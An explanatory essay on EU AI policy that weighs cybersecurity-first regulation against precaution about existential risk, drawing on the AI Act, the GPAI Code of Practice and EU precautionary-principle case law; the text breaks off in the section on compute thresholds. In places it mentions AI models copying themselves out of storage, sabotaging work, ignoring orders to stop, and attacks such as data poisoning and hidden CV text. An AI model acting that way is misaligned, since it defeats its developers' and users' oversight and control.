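# Should European Union AI regulation put cybersecurity safeguards before precautions against existential risk?

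## The two positions and the law they argue about

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act is product-safety law, like the rules for toys, lifts and medical devices, and sets conditions that companies must meet before selling a product in Europe. A smaller part covers the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. Companies that build the most advanced of these models must identify and reduce dangers to society at large.

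The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021, and people have argued since about which dangers its rules should address first. Supporters of the cybersecurity-first view want the rules to rest on concrete security requirements, technical standards and existing compliance procedures. Supporters of the precautionary view want the rules to guard also, or first, against catastrophic or existential harm whose likelihood nobody has established. These names are shorthand, and one person can accept parts of both views.

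The strongest case for putting cybersecurity first is that attacks on computer systems happen every day, engineers know how to stop many of them, and inspectors can check whether a company has taken the right steps. On this view, companies know what such rules require, and courts can decide whether they complied. Nobody can run a comparable check on a duty to prevent human extinction, and working on that duty leaves officials less time for flaws that criminals exploit now. Supporters also argue that many of the speculative dangers would come through computer systems, so better security would reduce them too.

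The precautionary case starts from how product-safety law improves after accidents. A lift injures someone, the authorities recall the model, and a committee tightens the standard. That works when society can absorb the first accident, but if the harm is irreversible, a regulator who waits for proof will get it too late to use it. *Risk without borders*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, adds that developers deploy quickly under extreme competitive pressure, which makes regulation more important as a guard against catastrophe.

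Both arguments have a weakness. Supporters of putting cybersecurity first assume that engineers can already test for the dangers most worth regulating. Supporters of precaution struggle to say when a company has done enough, because a terrible enough outcome can seem to justify any burden.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk for AI systems. At the top level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025; the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. High-risk systems, the second level, must meet product-safety requirements because of how they are used. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams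 or credit applicants, or assists in robotic surgery. Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, are subject to disclosure requirements, and those at the lowest level, such as spam filters, are not. General-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products, have separate rules because they have no single use to classify. All providers of these models must meet some transparency requirements, and providers of the most advanced ones must also manage "systemic risk". National authorities enforce the rules for AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

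### How a legal requirement becomes something an inspector can check

Since 1985, the EU has made product law under what officials then named the New Approach. As the European Ombudsman describes it, legislators set only "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, which gives engineers very little guidance on what to build. The Commission therefore asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on cybersecurity and nine other subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, a joint committee founded in June 2021 drafts the standards, with experts from industry, academia and civil society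 who apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials observe meetings but do not write the text. In May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment on it.

Once the committee has finished a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act. If the standard reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then presume that a company which follows the standard meets the legal requirement it covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity. The Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, since the authority now has to show that the product falls short. A company may satisfy the law by other means, but it then has to show that it complies.

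The provider must still carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. It does this through its own internal controls or, for some products, through a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to test and certify. The provider then adds the CE marking. After the sale, market surveillance authorities in each country inspect products and can have them withdrawn or recalled.

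Much of the appeal of the cybersecurity-first view comes from this sequence. Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects standards to be a major compliance tool where AI and cybersecurity law meet, though she does not argue for that view. She notes that both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, use standards and attach the presumption to them.

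The sequence has two limits. First, somebody must still decide how much security is "appropriate", and the procedure moves that decision from a parliament to a committee. Kamara and Bassini, in *The Cybersecurity and AI Nexus in the EU Digital Acquis*, report that legal scholars regard such choices as value-laden, even though they look technical. Second, *The risk of unreliable standards* raises a related worry about who makes these choices, because CEN and CENELEC sit on the advisory body that the Commission consults about the requests they receive.

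The other limit matters more for this dispute. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, allows harmonised standards to give the presumption to general-purpose models too, but the standards now in preparation cover only high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models instead have the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document that shows them how to comply with the Act, but the European Commission says explicitly that only harmonised standards give the presumption. The part of the system that the cybersecurity-first view relies on most therefore does not cover the most capable models.

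### Four things that people call cybersecurity

Kamara and Bassini found the word "cybersecurity" more than fifty times in the AI Act. In the argument over priorities, the word refers to at least four different tasks, and a person who wants cybersecurity to come first may mean any of them.

*System security* means protecting an AI system from people who want to change how it behaves. A fraudster might slip false records into the data that trains a credit-scoring system so that it approves loans it should refuse. The Act treats system security as a matter of safety for high-risk systems. In *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation she gave as an AI Office official, Laura Jugel concluded that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is by definition not safe. Kamara and Bassini point out that the Act's requirement of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity applies only to high-risk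 systems, so it does not cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

*Weight security* means protecting a model from theft. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model and can strip out its guardrails. An employee might, for example, carry out an unreleased model's weights on a disk. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) must state which attackers they intend to withstand. These must include at least insiders and a group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The code lists standard security measures: a register of every stored copy, strong encryption, few people with access, and regular inspections of the data centre. The duty ends when a company publishes the weights for download, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that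 anybody can already download.

*Cyber offence* is the use of an AI model to find, build or carry out attacks on computer systems. A criminal with little training might ask a model to find a flaw in a water company's control software and write a program that exploits it. Securing the data centre does not stop this criminal, who can use the model as a paying customer. Remedies include training the model to refuse such requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and restricting access to vetted users. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* therefore lists them as safety measures, separate from its security measures.

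*General cybersecurity* is the protection of Europe's networks and products, whether or not they contain AI. It includes routine work such as keeping a hospital's servers up to date. The NIS2 Directive imposes risk management and incident reporting on organisations in essential sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from industrial software to household appliances. Some high-risk AI products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Kamara and Bassini explain that such a product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act and the product has passed its conformity assessment.

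These jobs call for different policies. A person worried about system security wants the harmonised standard finished and cares a good deal about hiring software and medical devices. Someone worried about cyber offence wants the most advanced models tested before release, whatever their eventual use, which is close to what supporters of precaution ask for. The slogan "cybersecurity first" covers both concerns, and some of the quarrel between the two camps comes from that ambiguity.

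### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

The 68 terms that the Act defines, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include "systemic risk" but neither "catastrophic risk" nor "existential risk".

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The definition does not require mass death, so a discriminatory pattern that one model carried into thousands of products could qualify.

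"Catastrophic risk" has no legal definition here, but it ordinarily means a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. An existential danger from an advanced model could count as a systemic risk under the Act, but only if it is "reasonably foreseeable", and much of the legal argument is about whether it is.

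Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, however large or small the harm. An office assistant program that keeps deleting files after its user has ordered it to stop is a small, recoverable case. Advocates of precaution worry about a far more capable system that nobody can stop, which would be one of several routes to existential harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists loss of control among the four risks that companies following the Code must always assess. The others are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Commission also named loss of control in a press release about the Code, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

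The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before science has established how likely it is, provided the action passes a legal test of proportionality. According to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories of the Code accept that the principle has an important role when the available data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a systemic risk. They also accept that companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption when deciding which risks to examine.

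Part of the difficulty behind the principle is arithmetic. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Suppose a failure would kill all eight billion people alive. At a probability of one in ten thousand a year, the expected loss is 800,000 lives a year, which would justify a very large effort. At one in ten million it is 800, fewer than die in many ordinary industries. No test available today can establish which probability is closer to the truth, or whether both are far too high or too low. Supporters of the cybersecurity-first view conclude that this calculation should not drive legislation. Supporters of precaution answer that a regulator who leaves out the expected loss is also guessing, because omitting it in practice sets it at zero.

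### The same rule for different reasons

Even so, the two camps can often support the same text. The clearest case is how the *Code of Practice for GPAI* treats insiders. Its definition of "insider threats" covers disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models. A company must protect its weights against a model that copies itself out of secure storage or sabotages the work around it, just as it must against an employee who might steal them. A security engineer can support the rule as sound access control that treats the model as another untrusted user. Someone who fears loss of control can support it because a model that has copied itself beyond its developer's reach is close to what they fear. The reporting duty also covers both human theft and a model's own actions. A company must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, including either kind of loss of its weights,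 within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The disagreement has practical consequences when resources are scarce, as skilled officials are. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter issued a statement, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, and they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties. That is a large staff for so few companies, and people who can judge an evaluation of a frontier model are hard to hire at public-sector pay. The trade-off is fairly indirect, though, because national authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and leaving a post at the AI Office empty does not give them another inspector for medical devices.

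Companies can also put only limited effort into compliance, and the evidence on this point does not favour either side. A signatory of the Code must normally engage independent evaluators, give its testing teams adequate time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and methods) and write a long report on each model. The largest developers can bear this more easily than a small firm. But the standards route has also proved burdensome. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and postponed its high-risk duties, attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected to the late preparation of standards and the late creation of national assessment frameworks. A company that must comply before a standard exists has to work out for itself what "appropriate" requires.

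The two positions differ most over what a company must show before any harm has occurred. Under a harmonised standard, a provider that has followed the specification can sell, and an authority that objects must prove its case. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* instead requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to justify in detail to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable. The provider must do this by the time the model goes on the market, and must include its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail. Supporters of the cybersecurity-first view can accept this for cyber offence, where an evaluator can set a model to attack a test network and count how often it gets in. They have more reason to resist it for loss of control, where a company may have to show that a danger is absent when nobody has yet observed it at the scale the company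 is asked to rule out.

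## 2021 to 2023: warnings of extinction reach a product-safety law

The first draft of the AI Act contained nothing about human extinction. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), dated 21 April, sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. According to the draft's first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), the law was meant to improve the EU's internal market while giving a high level of protection to health, safety and fundamental rights.

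Most of this draft would have satisfied supporters of the cybersecurity-first view. It required high-risk systems to withstand attackers who tamper with training data or inputs, and it relied on harmonised standards for the detail. The draft also took a precautionary approach to some uses by banning them outright, including social scoring by public authorities. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, regards the bans in the final Act as a de facto application of the precautionary principle, since legislators prohibited the practices before the harm occurred. But the legislators were mostly concerned about losses of dignity, privacy and equal treatment.

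The draft regulated uses of AI, so it had no rules for general-purpose models. A small firm that built a CV-sorting tool on another company's large language model would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, even though it could not inspect the model's training data or fix the model. The other company could do both but would have had no duties under the draft.

### ChatGPT, two open letters and a speech

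OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, were still working on their versions of the Act. The gap in the draft now concerned a product that millions of people used. The Council's version of December 2022 would have allowed the Commission to extend some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems later. Parliament went further in June 2023 and wrote separate duties for "foundation models", its term for large models on which many products are built. Developers would have had to identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The CV-sorting firm's problem was enough reason to support these duties, even for people who did not believe AI could cause extinction.

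The warnings of extinction came from outside the EU institutions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and by hundreds of academics and engineers.

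Commission president Ursula von der Leyen (2023) read that sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. She added that AI was moving faster than even its developers had expected, and asked Parliament and the Council to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also proposed a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one that advises governments on climate change, and promised start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers.

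Von der Leyen's speech gave the risk of extinction official standing while negotiators were deciding what to require of large models. She proposed no rule against that risk and asked for no change to the draft, and a person who worried only about biased hiring software could have supported everything on her list. It is hard to say how much the speech influenced the negotiators, since Parliament had adopted its rules for those models three months earlier.

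In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first, and they wanted the law to regulate only uses of AI, as the 2021 draft had. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers, had warned that heavy rules would hold them back. The three governments argued for industry and innovation, not for putting cybersecurity first, and their plan would have left the security of the models largely to the developers as well. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop binding duties, and the compromise of December 2023 kept them, with heavier ones for the most capable models.

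### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

By then the warnings had drawn criticism from people who wanted strong AI rules but thought extinction was the wrong reason for them. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, criticizes longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be the first priority of policymakers today. One of its complaints is that longtermists would rather discuss a hypothetical extinction than regulate the AI that hospitals, employers and public offices already use.

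CEPS also objects to the longtermists' method. Policymakers normally compare the effects of a measure over time with those of doing nothing. They discount, or give less weight to, later effects, partly because money could earn a return in the meantime and partly because the effects may never happen. CEPS says longtermists in effect set the discount rate at zero and so let one worst case override everything else. It argues that they then neglect other threats to humanity, such as pandemics and climate change, which AI might help to reduce. It adds that they have no way to weigh survival against education, meaningful work or healthy ecosystems.

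This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to the precautionary view. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a harm a hundred years away counts for 2% of the same harm today, while a harm ten years away counts for 68%. Someone who fears loss of control within a decade can therefore accept ordinary discounting and be concerned only with people already alive. CEPS also uses the discount rate to cover both how much future lives matter and how likely the catastrophe is, but these are separate judgements. An analyst can value future lives as highly as present ones and still give the catastrophe a very low probability.

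A harsher version of the objection concerns motive. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, writes for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He contrasts AI companies with the tobacco industry, which from 1953 asked for ever more research to put off regulation. He argues that AI executives instead advertise a huge future danger, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and makes the executives look like the only people able to manage what they have built. He points out that no executive who signed the March 2023 letter went on to pause. He also notes that von der Leyen praised American companies' voluntary commitments shortly after quoting the extinction statement.

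The first point is a fair reason to doubt the executives. The second is weaker, because between the two passages von der Leyen urged legislators to adopt a binding law quickly. Kayser-Bril adds that she pushed to weaken much of the Act a few months later, but he gives no example, and the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties dates from 2026. He also attributes the May statement to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, omitting the many academics who signed it and had no product to protect. Even if the companies repeated the warning for selfish reasons, it could still be true.

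The two critics disagree about whether the distraction happened. CEPS concluded in January 2024 that the alarm had not swayed EU regulators, and it was pleased that the agreed text did not mention extinction. Kayser-Bril believes the strategy worked. The 2023 record supports CEPS's view, since legislators kept the rules on hiring, credit and policing and added duties for models.

Supporters of precaution also make an argument that does not depend on anybody's motives. Legislators can tighten a rule on hiring software after it fails, but they cannot fix a rule after an irreversible catastrophe. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) makes a similar point about slow-acting hazards. Some risks show their effects only after ten or twenty years, or in later generations, and the Commission observed that authorities can reduce such risks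 only at the time of exposure, "that is to say immediately". The time for effective action may therefore end well before the harm appears. This is a reason to act early if the danger is real, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. People could make the same argument about any disaster they can imagine, though EU law has a test for distinguishing real dangers from imagined ones.

### The legal test for precaution

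The EU treaty in force in 2000 mentioned the precautionary principle once, in its title on the environment, and did not define it. The European Commission's communication explained how it intended to apply the principle to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment.

An authority must first identify a possible harmful effect. Scientists then assess it as completely as the data allow. They identify the hazard, describe how it does damage, estimate how many people or places it could reach, and combine these into a judgment of likelihood and severity, stating at each step what they do not know. Precaution becomes relevant when this work gives reasonable grounds for concern but leaves too much uncertainty for a full assessment. Politicians then decide how to respond, because the Commission regards the acceptable level of risk as a political question. They may ban the product, restrict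 it, pay for research, warn the public or do nothing, but a lack of proof of cause and effect does not excuse inaction. They should also consider a minority scientific view if the people who hold it are credible.

Any measure must then be proportionate to the level of protection the authority has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk, which hardly ever exists. It must treat like cases alike and be consistent with earlier measures in similar fields. The authority must compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, though it need not reduce them all to money. It must also review the measure as the science develops, rather than by a fixed date. The measure stays in place as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high.

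Two lawsuits that drug companies brought in 1999 let a court rule on these ideas. For years, farmers had mixed small doses of antibiotics into animal feed to make the animals grow faster. In December 1998 the Council banned four of these additives because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass the resistance to people, so that related medicines would stop working for them. Nobody had proved that this happened with the antibiotics concerned. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, and Alpharma, Europe's largest supplier of another, bacitracin zinc, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release, reports that the companies accused the Council of chasing zero risk for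 political reasons.

The evidence against virginiamycin was far from complete. Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, recounts that Denmark banned it first, although Danish doctors did not yet use the related medicines and the Danish report itself found no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said that nobody could make a full assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted a new study on live rats, which the committee dismissed as adding nothing. The Council imposed the ban against the committee's advice.

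On 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance upheld the ban in both cases. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it held that an authority does not have to wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are "fully apparent", but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the concern, even if they do not prove it. When the authority decides how much risk is too much, it may consider how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible.

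The court also left politicians considerable discretion. Segnana explains that they may reject a scientific committee's advice if they give reasons of a comparable scientific standard. The committee had never given an opinion on bacitracin zinc, but the court accepted that the Council could reason from what scientists knew about other antibiotics of the same class. Judges look for obvious errors and do not choose between rival scientists. On proportionality, the Court of First Instance asked whether the measure was suitable and necessary, whether a less restrictive one would have been enough, and whether its drawbacks were out of proportion to its aim. Where legislators have wide discretion, it would annul only a manifestly inappropriate measure.

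### Would existential risk have passed?

Nobody asked a court this question in 2023, and the answer would probably have depended on which measure the EU wanted to defend. The subject matter is no obstacle to applying the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance applied it to agricultural policy because health protection forms part of all EU policies, and the same reasoning should extend to a law on the internal market.

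The antibiotics cases do much to help supporters of precaution. The Council won without a figure for the probability that resistance would pass to people. The danger lay largely in the future, since doctors in Denmark did not yet rely on the medicines in question. The court gave weight to the fact that resistance is, in words Segnana quotes, "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", and extinction is completely irreversible. The bacitracin ruling also helps, because if officials may reason from one antibiotic to others of its class, they can argue that failures in today's models are evidence about more capable models of the same kind. The signatories of the May 2023 statement included some of the most respected researchers in the field, so even a court that saw them as a minority would have had to take them seriously.

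The opposing case is that scientists had observed the mechanism in the antibiotics cases. They had found resistant bacteria around the world and had studies of transfer from animals to people, and the World Health Organization had recommended ending the practice. They lacked only an estimate of the size of the risk. For existential risk in 2023, researchers also lacked evidence for most of the mechanism. They could point to systems that had pursued unintended goals in experiments, but they relied mainly on argument to link this behaviour to extinction. The May statement is one sentence long and describes neither a hazard nor how it would reach people, so a judge would have found no scientific assessment in it to review. The court also warned against acting on hypothetical risks in fields where nobody can prove that a risk is absent. A developer cannot prove that a future model will never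 escape control, and a rule that demanded such proof would come close to the zero-risk approach that the court rejected.

The evidence of 2023 would probably have supported a duty to test the most capable models and report serious incidents. Such a duty is less restrictive than a ban, and it produces the missing data, as the European Commission wanted any precautionary measure to do. The six-month pause would have been much harder to defend on existential grounds alone, because a court would have asked why testing was not enough. Courts judge a measure by what the authority knew, or should have known, when it acted, so the loss-of-control evidence of 2026 could support a later measure but would not count in judging one from 2023.

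The test also affects who has to prove what. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of the communication, notes that consumers must normally show that a product is dangerous, except for goods such as medicines and pesticides. Under the precautionary principle, an authority may require the producer to show that the product is not dangerous, but only case by case. Legislators therefore have a precedent for placing this burden on the developers of a few very capable models, but not on every AI company.

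### A worked example with invented numbers

The law requires a comparison of costs and benefits, which gives odd results when applied to existential risk. In an example with invented figures, cyberattacks are certain to cost Europe €100 billion, and a set of security rules would cut that loss by 20%, saving €20 billion.

Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost €1,000 trillion, roughly ten years of the world's economic output. The expected cost, probability multiplied by loss, is €1 trillion, or ten times the cyber loss. Whether rules against the catastrophe are worth more than the security rules depends on how much of the danger they remove. If they cut the probability by 1%, from 0.1% to 0.099%, they save an expected €10 billion and the security rules are the better choice. If they cut it by 5%, they save €50 billion and are better than the security rules. The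 two sets of rules are equal at a cut of 2%.

That threshold moves with the other guesses:

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected cost | Cut needed to match the security rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | €100 billion | 20% |
| 0.1% | €1 trillion | 2% |
| 1% | €10 trillion | 0.2% |

The size of the loss matters just as much. €1,000 trillion works out to €125,000 for each of the eight billion people alive, which many would call far too little for a life. At €1 million a life, the threshold at a 0.1% chance drops to 0.25%. Discounting at 4% a year has the opposite effect, raising the threshold from 2% to about 3% for a catastrophe ten years away. For one a hundred years away, the expected cost today falls to €19.8 billion, so even rules that removed the danger completely would be worth slightly less than the security rules. CEPS's point about discounting is therefore decisive for catastrophes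 in the distant future but makes little difference for those in the next decade.

The arithmetic proves that a small probability alone does not justify ignoring a danger. But a regulator can count only the part of the expected loss that its rules would remove, so even an enormous expected loss is not enough to put that danger first. That part could be small for the EU because many of the most advanced developers work elsewhere, although they may change a model everywhere to sell it in Europe.

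The example does not show which rules should come first in reality, and better data would help much more with estimating the effect on cyberattacks than the effect on the catastrophe. Officials could compare losses from cyberattacks before and after the security rules and learn roughly whether the cut was 20% or 5%. They could not do this for the catastrophe, because a 5% cut would raise the chance of escaping it only from 99.9% to 99.905%, and people who escaped could not tell which chance they had faced. Officials could only check intermediate steps, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to stop, and then argue about what the results imply.

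The example also treats the two sets of rules as alternatives, though some rules serve both aims. The savings from protecting a model's weights from theft, for instance, would count on both sides of the comparison.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's work, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines, even though the Act's definition of risk implies a calculation. They argue that the Act implies looking at severity first. They also warn of "risk hacking", in which a company free to choose its own method picks one that puts its system in a lower category. They are writing about the Act's categories for AI systems, but the temptation would be greater when estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because a developer could change the estimate a hundredfold and no later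 observation would show that it was wrong.

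## 2024: what the adopted AI Act requires

The December 2023 compromise became law in a regulation dated 13 June 2024. The regulation contains two sets of duties, and both include cybersecurity. Companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, must make those systems hard to manipulate. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as the language model inside that tool, must identify and reduce dangers to society and protect the model from theft.

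### Article 15: the security of high-risk systems

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state its accuracy in the instructions. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example through a backup that takes over when a component fails. A system that keeps learning after its sale also needs protection against feedback loops. For example, a recruitment tool could grow more biased as it learns from its own past choices. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to exploit a weakness to change how the system is used or what it produces.

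The article lists several attacks specific to AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false records in the training data, so that the recruitment tool learns to favour graduates of one college. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component, such as a language model that the provider downloaded and built into the tool. An adversarial example is an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with hidden text that raises the applicant's score. A confidentiality attack extracts information that the system should not reveal. The recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces beside the article mentions one type, membership inference, in which an outsider works out whether a particular person's file was in the training data.

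A provider must guard against these attacks only "where appropriate", and its measures must fit the circumstances and the risks. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for recruiters, quotes recitals that give a little more guidance. Under these recitals, the right level of cybersecurity depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the provider should also consider the computers and networks the system runs on.

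An engineer cannot tell from any of this whether a tool is good enough if hidden text can fool it one time in fifty. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's definition of robustness and the provisions built on it are still not specific enough, and that nobody yet knows how much detail the standards will add. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not mention cybersecurity, so the detail on security has to come from the harmonised standards.

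Article 15 also leaves out much of what people mean by AI security. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the article covers how a system behaves when somebody interferes with it, not the theft or copying of the underlying model. A lawyer might argue that copying a model is a confidentiality attack, but the article mainly covers systems that an outsider has altered. A system that goes wrong when nobody is attacking it counts at most as a case of errors or faults.

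Companies do not have to comply with Article 15 until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. These dates, as amended in 2026, come from AI Act Documents' *Article 15*, part of an online edition of the law. The duties for the most capable models have applied since 2 August 2025. This order is roughly the opposite of what the cybersecurity-first view would suggest, although the rules for those models also include security duties.

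### Article 55: four duties for the most capable models

AI Act Documents' *Article 55* sets out what the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must do.

The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harm so that the provider can fix the problem. This requirement depends on such protocols existing, and in 2024 they were better established for cyber offence than for loss of control.

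The provider must also assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may come from developing the model, selling it or using it. The word "possible" makes this duty precautionary, because the provider has to look for dangers before anyone has been hurt. Since the duty covers risks from development, it seems to apply before the model is sold, although the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

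The provider must record serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. It must do so "without undue delay", but the article sets no specific number of days.

The last duty is adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Recital 115* page lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, cyberattacks and attempts to get round the model's safety measures among the threats this covers. A provider can secure the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and control who may enter the building.

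Article 55 covers both security and the prevention of catastrophe, and the Act does not rank them. Prevention depends partly on security, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety training.

But the division between models and systems leaves what *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025), a legal analysis from Stockholm University, calls a regulatory blind spot. Suppose a small company builds an office assistant on one of the most capable models and lets it send emails and run programs. The assistant is not a high-risk system, so Article 15 does not apply, and the company has few duties beyond transparency. The model's developer must consider risks from use, but may know little about the tools this assistant can use. Carey accepts that the obvious remedy, more duties for companies that build on the models, could overburden small firms and spread responsibility among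 many of them.

### The catastrophes the legislators had in mind

The Act defines systemic risk without naming particular hazards. It lists them in a recital, a passage that explains the law and helps courts interpret it but creates no duty by itself.

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. It also lists dangers that "international approaches have so far identified". Models might lower the barriers to making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help people find and exploit software flaws, or control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The recital also includes models that copy themselves or train other models, and "unintended issues of control relating to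 alignment with human intent", which is close to what this debate calls loss of control.

The recital does not use the words "existential" or "extinction". The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city, field of activity or community, though its list of risks is open-ended and does not exclude anything worse. The legislators accepted several of the mechanisms described by people who warn of extinction, but did not adopt their conclusion.

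Both camps can quote this recital, because it lists both cyber offence and loss of control. Its wording on these dangers is more guarded than on accidents and public health, though, since it reports only that international approaches have identified a need to "pay attention" to them. A developer could argue that self-copying was not yet "reasonably foreseeable", as part of the definition requires. The European Commission has since taken the opposite position on loss of control, which it includes among the systemic risks when introducing its guidelines on general-purpose models. The Code of Practice also includes it.

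### How the Act picks out the most capable models

A model has systemic risk in the legal sense if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, technical tests and benchmarks can establish this, or the Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

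Because tests take time and can be disputed, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations. Each operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not their speed.

A simple formula gives a good estimate for most language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

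Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens therefore needs:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

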